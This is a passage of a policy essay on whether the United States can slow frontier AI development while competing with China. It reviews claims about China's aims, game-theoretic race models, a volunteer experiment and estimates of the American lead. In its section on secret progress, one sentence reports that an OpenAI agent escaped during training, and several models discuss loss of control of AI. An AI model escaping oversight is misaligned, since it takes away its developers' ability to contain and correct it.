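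China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Qian argues that China is constrained mainly by a lack of chips and memory. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it cannot substitute for better ones. If the United States slowed down, China would have the same shortage of chips.

The third claim is that China, as a surveillance state with more than a billion people, must have more data. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and then refine it with specialised exercises and feedback, a stage known as post-training. Chinese and American laboratories use largely the same material for the first stage, because only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese and large Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their data. Post-training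 is becoming more important, and Qian cites an estimate that its share of the computing power used by OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent in late 2026. Street camera footage is of little use for post-training, and Chinese laboratories still buy specialised training data.

Qian argues persuasively that these strengths would do little for China at the frontier in the short run. But they may still help China spread AI through its economy or use it in war. Someone who cares mainly about those uses could accept all her figures and still worry about slowing down.

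A government could answer her objection by fixing the terms in advance. It might promise that whenever independent tests put the lead above six months, developers would give up half of the excess. A 12-month lead would then allow three months of delay. People could dispute the six-month threshold, but they could not raise it each time the country reached it. But if AI greatly speeds up research, models six months apart could differ far more than they do now, and a government might reasonably want to change the threshold.

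Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the number of months by which American models lead is what matters most. He thinks America's real advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. With that much more, the United States could let its models' lead shrink and still do research faster than China when it chose to. He also argues that slowing down would give American laboratories time to protect themselves against spies. He therefore sees slowing down as partly a way to secure the lead, whereas Qian heard in Washington that the lead should be secured first. Parrack's argument depends on the United States keeping its chip controls.

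### Who promoted the idea of a race

Other critics doubt that China is running the race Americans describe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon found these fears useful. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work). He said his company needed billions of dollars of public money to compete, but one official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch.

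In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the threat from China to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

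People worried about AI's dangers also helped to spread the idea. Officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to build it could gain lasting dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how this belief turned the competition into one that only one side could win. The administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. Transformer lists the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among the groups that seem to have shaped the administration's thinking. The foundation has close links to Anthropic and is Transformer's main funder.

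The history shows that many people had a motive to exaggerate, but not that they were wrong, since a contractor can make money from a real threat. The idea of a race also doesn't support any one policy by itself. Anthropic uses it to argue against selling chips to China, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position depends on a further claim about how the United States would win, and that claim deserves at least as much scrutiny as the claim that there is a race.

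### What China wants

China wants to lead in AI. Its government set that goal in a 2017 plan and, Anthropic notes, has since put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. The Chinese military hopes AI will help it catch up with and eventually surpass the American military, and it has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

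But the government's plans don't describe a race to AGI. Its main programme, AI+, aims to spread AI through industry and never mentions AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Money is scarcer too, as Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

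A public plan is weak evidence of what a government would do in secret, so the lack of a central computing project is better evidence of China's intentions than the wording of its AI+ plan. Both fit Alexander's view on Astral Codex Ten that China hopes to win on applications, copying American advances while it spends about ten years catching up in chips. He doubts that China's leaders believe in superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because if they did, they would be more alarmed at being a year or two behind.

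A country with this strategy is a real competitor, but it differs from the one Silicon Valley warns about. If the United States slowed down, such a rival would have less to copy and might not try very hard to take the lead at the frontier. It would keep putting AI to use, and a slowdown in American research would do little to prevent that. But China's aims could change, since a clear chance to overtake the United States might tempt it into the race it has so far mostly avoided.

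### The same suspicion about safety

Executives who might exaggerate the Chinese threat to avoid rules might also exaggerate AI's dangers to get rules that suit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company, Anthropic, was winning. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei also wants governments to require other developers to accept outside evaluators, so the two differ mainly on how much say the companies should have.

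The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also backed the proposal. They could hope to catch up while Anthropic held back. Self-interest can explain support from both the leader and its rivals, so it is a poor guide to who is sincere. A more useful test is how much each measure would hurt the person proposing it. Outside evaluators would see Anthropic's own mistakes, while chip controls would mostly hurt Chinese developers and American chip companies. In a second essay on pacing, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

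China's government was more hostile. Asked about Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of using safety to hold back Chinese AI and keep American companies dominant.

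Beijing wants fewer controls on its technology, so it has its own reason to present them as an attack. But the Global Times was right that the essay contained measures against China, since Amodei openly asked for them. The newspaper also made a safety argument, quoted in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. It offered little support for this, but a country that cannot learn from others' accidents may well repeat them.

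### How American aims affect Chinese caution

China's caution may also depend on what its leaders think the United States would do with a large lead. They have much more reason to cut corners on safety if they expect to lose power than if they expect to lose only some export markets.

Suppose a rival country's leaders believe that skipping safety tests would raise the chance of a catastrophic accident from 5 to 15 percent, but lower the chance of a decisive American lead from 50 to 30 percent. If they thought such a lead only a tenth as bad as the accident, they would run the tests, because 10 points of extra accident risk outweigh a tenth of 20 points. If they believed the same odds but distrusted American aims enough to think the lead as bad as the accident, they would skip the tests.

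Some American proposals would encourage the darker view. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a strategy in which allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary chips from their rivals. As Transformer summarises it, authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits or face a superior military. The first option would require the Chinese Communist Party to give up power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI powerful enough to provide it.

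Anthropic expects a large lead to deter Chinese aggression and give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. That could be true once the lead was too large to close. While the United States was still building it, however, Chinese leaders might think they could prevent it by hurrying. The policy could therefore make China most reckless before any benefit arrived, in the same years when Amodei wants more caution.

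Some evidence suggests that American aims already affect the Chinese debate. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American plan for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules, according to Transformer. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, one of China's top security officials, published an essay warning that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political and ideological security, The Korea Times reports. Despite such fears, the two governments still agreed to an AI dialogue less than two weeks later.

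The argument applies only if Chinese leaders think AI could decide who holds power. If Alexander is right that they don't believe in superintelligence, they have less reason to fear an American lead, and American talk of dominance may do little harm for now. Their view may be changing. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who reacted to Claude Mythos by saying that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had set up a Gatling gun.

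The United States could try to reassure China without giving up its lead. It could say that it does not seek to overthrow the Chinese government, offer China a share in AI's benefits without demanding political change, and help it prevent accidents. The statement would not slow American developers, but Chinese officials would probably judge American aims more by the chip controls than by anything a president said.

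## What models of technology races say about when the two diverge

Anthropic expects a larger American lead to make AI development safer, while its critics expect that pursuing one will make China more reckless. Both effects can occur in a simple mathematical model that later researchers have built on. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

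Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

The last parameter is enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

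### The gap divided by the enmity

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the next team, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a rival's success half as much as its own. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, which would give it a 60 percent chance of success if it won, the follower could overtake it by going just below 0.4. Winning that way would be worth about 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3 (half of 0.6). The follower would therefore cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay ahead.

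The cutting stops when the leader's safety level reaches 0.4. To win from there, the follower would have to cut its own level to 0.2, and winning at that level would be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to undercut.

In general, the follower can win only by setting its safety level below the leader's by the whole capability gap. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the gap is *g* and the enmity is *e*, winning is worth *s* − *g* to the follower and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore gives up when *s* is at most *g* ÷ *e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is *g* ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

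With the same gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

The formula supports Anthropic's view that a lead allows more caution, since doubling the gap doubles the leader's safety level until it reaches the maximum. But halving the enmity has the same effect. Restrictions on chip sales could plausibly widen the gap and also raise enmity. If they widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would stay the same.

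The leader in this model also uses its whole lead for safety, because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. A government that wants dominance for its own sake would keep some of the lead, so the formula would overstate how careful that government would be.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the second-placed team is likely to be closer to the leader. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to 42 percent.

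### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People who think a race with China is unavoidable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so restraint diverges from its interest even if its rival has stopped. Both would still be better off if both held back, but they would need penalties or some other way to hold each other to a common rule.

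In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is therefore in each country's interest only if the other also holds back, and the countries mainly need to convince each other that they will.

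How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back depends on the payoffs. With the numbers above, it should hold back if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. If the payoff for racing alone were 9 instead of 2, it would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. If that payoff were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the country would do better to race even if it were certain its rival would hold back.

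Katzke and Futerman therefore have to show that winning alone would not be worth much. For the sake of argument, they accept race advocates' beliefs that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They then point out three dangers. A nuclear-armed rival that saw itself about to lose might attack the leader's data centres. Losing control of a system able to defeat any army would be terrible. The few people who controlled the system could use it against their own country's democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

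The danger of attack complicates the case for guarding model weights. China can keep up if its spies can steal American work, so preventing theft gives it a stronger reason to use force before the American project is finished. In ordinary competition, protecting the weights serves the national interest, but it could become risky if both governments thought the winner would hold power over the loser.

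Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it would go ahead. If it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent, it would hold back, even though the technology would be just as dangerous. This is a good reason to find out what China is doing, since there are doubts about whether it is racing to build such a system at all.

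Katzke and Futerman's argument depends heavily on superintelligence arriving suddenly. They say that if progress were gradual, rivals could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The dangers they describe would also be smaller, and the benefit of racing alone might be large enough to create an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. They also expect countries to be able to check on each other because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is harder to believe in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same kinds of systems that governments fear.

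### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that can produce either dilemma. It is a preprint without peer review, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Two countries each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and four variables determine the rest:

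- The **capability gap** is how far the leader is ahead.
- The **winner's advantage** is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win. At its maximum of 1, the loser gets nothing.
- The **cost of losing control** compares a catastrophe with the benefit of a safe win. Both countries suffer it, whoever causes it.
- **Technological uncertainty** is how much chance there is in who wins.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a country that raced wins, and no chance if a country that paused wins. They chose 15 percent after looking at surveys of AI researchers, but the results of such surveys vary a good deal.

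Suppose the two countries are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty (0.1 in the model). If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses raises its chance to about 82 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1, racing is worth about 0.57, so the country races. If the loss is 2, racing is worth only 0.45, so it pauses. The break-even loss is about 1.6, by the formulas in the paper's appendix.

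A country will pause while its rival races only if the harm from an accident exceeds about 8.9, because it would probably lose the race and would still be exposed to the rival's accident. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each country does whatever it expects the other to do.

The same formulas give different results when one country is ahead by 0.2, which would give it an 88 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice:

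| Cost of losing control | Countries level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause only with trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause only with trust | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the two countries are level, the kind of game they are in depends on how bad their governments think a catastrophe would be. If they put the harm below 1.6, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, a pause coincides with the national interest in the strong sense.

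In the model, a leader that is well ahead can pause alone and still probably win. The follower may not pause, because racing raises its chance of winning from about 12 to 38 percent. A pause then suits the leader in the strong sense but doesn't suit the follower at all. This resembles Amodei's proposal that democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. By pausing, the leader in the model accepts a substantial risk of being overtaken.

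A lead can also make the outcome worse. At a cost of 2, two evenly matched countries that trusted each other would both pause, and there would be no risk. With a gap of 0.2, the follower would race whatever the leader promised, and the chance of catastrophe would be nearly 6 percent. That is still much lower than the 15 percent chance if the countries were evenly matched and did not trust each other.

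A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the break-even points for level countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. An American promise to share AI's benefits would have this effect if China believed it. Doubling the uncertainty about who will win lowers the break-even points to about 0.8 and 2.2, because risk-taking is then less likely to decide the race.

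Lowering the assumed 15 percent to 5 percent brings the two break-even points closer together. In the model, a country gains speed only by accepting danger, so the same number sets both the speed and the danger. At 5 percent, the lower break-even point rises to about 2.9 because racing is safer, and the higher one falls to about 5.2 because a rival that races gains less speed. The model leaves out the possibility that a country could gain a lot of speed at little risk, or very little speed at great risk.

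Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because people see a loss of control as increasingly harmful. Their evidence about governments, such as the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, is mostly from 2023 and 2024. A president who calls the danger a hoax presumably expects almost no harm from a loss of control, in which case both countries race.

### Secret progress

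In the models so far, each country or team chooses once. In reality, a developer can slow down for a month, see what its rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than the companies can advance if they race. There is no danger while the leading company's capability stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

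Suppose two companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety. If racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, both companies are better off keeping pace when that risk is above 5 percent. They may still race, because each can gain by getting ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low and is not stable when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies could settle into either racing or keeping pace.

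Faster progress in safety research makes pacing more stable, because companies then give up less growth to stay safe. More patience about profits also makes it more stable. A government could speed up safety research by paying for it, without needing an agreement with a rival.

When one company is ahead under stable pacing, it races to a chosen distance above the safe level and then stops until either safety or its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, the leading country could lose its lead even if pacing is stable, which Trump says he wants to avoid.

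They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress until they release a model. A company that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so a longer delay before release makes secretly speeding up more tempting.

This is a problem for delaying release as a safety measure, because a delay widens the gap between what a developer has and what its rivals can see. Rivals may suspect the developer of racing in private and speed up their own work. The developer could reduce this suspicion by letting outside evaluators see its unreleased models, as Amodei proposes. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a hidden model is harmless until its release, but an OpenAI agent has already escaped during training.

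Armstrong and colleagues find that more information can make disaster more likely. In one case of their model, two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, meaning that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 67 percent if both teams know everything, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions.

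The models' results differ because the teams can use the information in different ways. Teams in the 2013 model have no agreement to keep and no second chance, so they can use it only to decide how much risk to take. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use it to notice when a rival has stopped pacing, and the prospect of being noticed helps deter each of them from stopping. Openness about capabilities therefore seems most useful once rivals have agreed to some restraint, and it could make a race without any agreement more dangerous.

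The price of computing power can also change how dangerous a race is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between performance and safety. When the competitors are alike, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if extra spending raises performance faster than safety, and less likely if it raises safety faster. Nobody knows which case applies to frontier AI. The result is also of little use for judging chip controls, which raise the price for only one side.

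### A race inside one country

People in Washington usually describe the race as one between the United States and China, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) leaves out foreign rivals and compares the speed of three competing laboratories with the speed of the same three under a common rule.

One model covers the period between AI that can automate AI engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each of three companies chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three stand to gain.

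In Gan's main example, three competing laboratories devote half their computing power to this research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that is best for the three together, they would devote 0.06 percent and take 69 months, with about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. That small share is eventually enough because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months.

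These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the one-half himself. He then calculated how strong competition would have to be for companies to behave this way, so his model doesn't show that they do. The 69 months and the 6 percent are outputs of the model, but they depend on these inputs and on how quickly safety research produces results.

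Two incentives make the companies go faster than they would like to as a group. They compete for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning it. Each company also counts only its own third of the shared loss and treats the rest as an externality.

Gan compares the forces by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. He measures danger on a scale where a 75 percent chance of catastrophe is about 139 points. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points a month is enough to make up for profits that arrive later. A competing company requires a reduction of about 8.3 points a month, of which 7.5 come from the contest and 0.5 from the externality.

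That makes the contest look far more important, but when Gan looks at the chance of catastrophe, the comparison depends on which force he removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance from 75 to 12 percent, about 91 percent of the improvement a common rule would bring. Removing the externality first cuts it to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards brings only 39 percent of the improvement. The forces multiply each other, because a company that bears a third of the harm gives three times as much weight to any gain from speed. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the improvement. If the chance of catastrophe under competition starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

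One laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single laboratory slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57 percent. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

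The Accord could still lead companies to do more safety work. But if all three companies raised the share of their computing power used for safety work from 5 to 25 percent, they would also race harder, because each month of delay would prevent less harm. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

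If much of the real race is domestic, the United States could reduce the danger without an agreement with China, at least for as long as its lead lasts. Gan's figures suggest how much it might gain:

| Delay under a common rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75 percent |
| About 4 months | 66 percent |
| About 10 months | 53 percent |
| 12 months | 47 percent |
| 51 months | 6 percent |

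A four-month delay would fit within the six-to-nine-month lead that Sacks described in June 2026, but it would remove only a small part of the danger. Getting most of the benefit would take a delay of several years, which would require either Chinese participation or a far longer lead than anyone claims.

Some of the speed that companies gain from competing does little for the country. When one American laboratory beats another to a new model, it takes customers and prestige from a company that also pays American taxes and employs American engineers. Such speed helps the country mainly by bringing the benefits of AI sooner and widening the lead over China. But this competition may be why the United States leads, and a rule that bound all its companies for years might make them less inventive.

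Gan's result on openness shows how domestic safety and the national lead can conflict. If every laboratory published its findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and in his model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But China would also get the findings. Secrecy protects American models from distillation, but it also keeps American laboratories racing each other.

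### A race between volunteers

These models assume that people calculate the consequences of their choices and act on the result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Volunteers recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward by one step, or Unsafe, which moved it by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

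The winner received a prize worth £2 but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. Players in the 10 percent group, added later, chose it 64 percent of the time. A player's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

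The opponent's behaviour seemed to matter more. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. But this may partly reflect pairs in which both players were reckless throughout. In an analysis that allows for differences between pairs, the odds were about 1.3 times as high for players who had just chosen Safe, and this result was slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

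The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by roughly a third. This effect is significant at the 5% level in only one of three versions of the statistical model (p = 0.048, 0.064 and 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate in the main analysis is in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

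The experiment is very weak evidence about how states behave. Its participants were anonymous, played for about 20 minutes and risked a few pounds. They couldn't negotiate or sign a treaty, and they had no advisers or voters. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game had no shared catastrophe, which is the main reason for restraint in the models of Roussel, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh. The results still give some reason to doubt that a higher stated risk will by itself make competitors careful. If people mostly copy their opponents, seeing a rival hold back may make them more careful than another warning would.

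### What would test the models

In all of these models, safety measures slow development, so none of them is a test of the claim that better security or reliability helps a country compete. They apply best to decisions about how fast to develop AI and whether to skip tests to finish first.

Models of technology races treat a country or company as a single actor with fixed aims, so they leave out presidents who discount dangers that would arise after their term. Most also assume that the race ends and the winner keeps the prize. If leadership in AI keeps changing hands, winning is worth less and restraint is easier than in these models.

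Within these limits, the models mostly agree on what makes restraint easier to sustain, and researchers could measure some of it:

| What makes restraint easier | A possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Governments think losing control would be much worse than losing the race | Confidential surveys of American and Chinese officials, with questions about specific trade-offs |
| Winning brings only a small or temporary advantage | How long followers take to match a new model, and how many customers have switched by then |
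| Extra time makes AI much safer | How often the same model breaks its instructions before and after a month of additional safety work |
| Skipping precautions gains little speed | Developers' records of how long each test or safeguard delayed their work |
| Rivals who have agreed to restraint soon notice cheating | The time between finishing a model internally and outsiders learning what it can do |

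The first is the hardest to measure, because officials may not know their own answer and have reasons to hide it if they do. The third is easier to measure and matters a lot in Gan's model. If safety research taught developers nothing, a slower pace would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

To find out how much of the race is domestic, researchers could look at what makes American companies change their plans. They could use internal records from OpenAI's competitors to see whether those companies sped up, slowed down or carried on during OpenAI's two training pauses, and whether they reacted more strongly to OpenAI or to new Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could collect this evidence without publishing commercial secrets. If the companies mostly react to each other, a common American rule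 could slow them without waiting for China. But companies that mostly react to Chinese models would probably resist the rule more strongly as their lead shrank.

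## How much of a lead safety measures would cost

How much safety measures would shrink the American lead over China depends on the measure, and on how much Chinese developers need American models to keep up. Tests and safety reports seem to shorten the lead by a few days. A long slowdown could shorten it by months, but some of the loss might be temporary.

### How long the lead is

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, the model with the highest score has always been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

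The gap is the age of the American models that the best Chinese models can match. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145. OpenAI's o3, released nearly seven months earlier in April, scored 147. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, so the average gap is more reliable than any one comparison.

The real lead may be longer. Epoch counts from the day a company releases a model, but ChinaTalk says Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, so it adds about two months to the lead. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment also found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are secret, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He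 says Chinese laboratories appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

The lead also changes over time. In July 2026, NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the best open-weight Chinese models to be four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. By November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts it at up to nine months, because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent American chips and copy American models. Seven months is a reasonable middle figure, but the evidence fits anything from four to ten.

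All these estimates are backward-looking. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will need to reach today's American level. This gap is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast China moves from now on. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the gap that matters to a government considering a slowdown is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America, for example by smuggling chips or distilling models. An American slowdown would reduce only what China gets from America.

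### What the ratios of computing power count

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary even more than estimates of the lead, mostly because they count different things.

| American advantage | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About 50 to 1 | The AI computing power each country produces |
| About 16 to 1 | The computing power available to each country's top AI laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad |
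| About 9 to 1 | The AI computing power of each country as a whole |
| About 3.5 to 1 | One leading American laboratory and one Chinese counterpart |

The first ratio, from 80,000 Hours, is much larger than the others because China gets most of its computing power from American chips that it buys, smuggles or rents. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to supply about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027.

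The 16-to-1 figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank whose chip sales projections Alexander used. ChinaTalk describes it as a comparison of top laboratories, while 80,000 Hours applies it to the two countries. The last two ratios come from Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought. His 9 to 1 seems the better guide to how much AI each country could use in its economy and armed forces. A comparison of laboratories is a better guide to who will build the best model, but the figures of 16 to 1 and 3.5 to 1 differ widely. Both could be right if the American total is split among many more large developers than the Chinese total.

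### What testing and disclosure laws cost

Scott Alexander estimates on Astral Codex Ten that safety laws would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power only to about 9.8-fold. He starts with the cost of testing models for dangerous abilities. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do this, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allows $25 million for OpenAI to do similar work itself. He expects OpenAI's next big model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the company's own testing would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

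People who work at AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested an estimate of 1 percent of training costs instead. He adds another 1 percent for the outside audits and chip tracking that safety advocates might ask for next. If training costs 2 percent more, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, rather than 10 times (10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8).

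Alexander also estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. On that basis, the 2 percent shortens the United States' lead by three to six days. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, the lead shrinks by one to two months.

However, the estimate counts delay as an expense, and a month's delay can cost a developer little money and still make its released models a month older than they need to be. A rule that held every new model for a month of tests would shorten the lead in released models by a month, unless it also slowed Chinese developers. The laws Alexander discusses require developers to test and report, and how much they delay a release depends on whether a company can do this work while it finishes the model.

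He also leaves out the response to a bad result. A company that finds its model can break into well-defended systems may have to build new safeguards, restrict who can use the model or stop developing it for a while. The test might cost $25 million and the response far more. He doesn't count strong protection against foreign spies or sales lost to limits on use either.

Anthropic's safety measures against distillation may cost it about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. That is well above Alexander's 2 percent, although his figure is a share of training costs, not revenue. But these measures make it harder for China to catch up, so they may well lengthen the American lead.

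### How much China gains by copying

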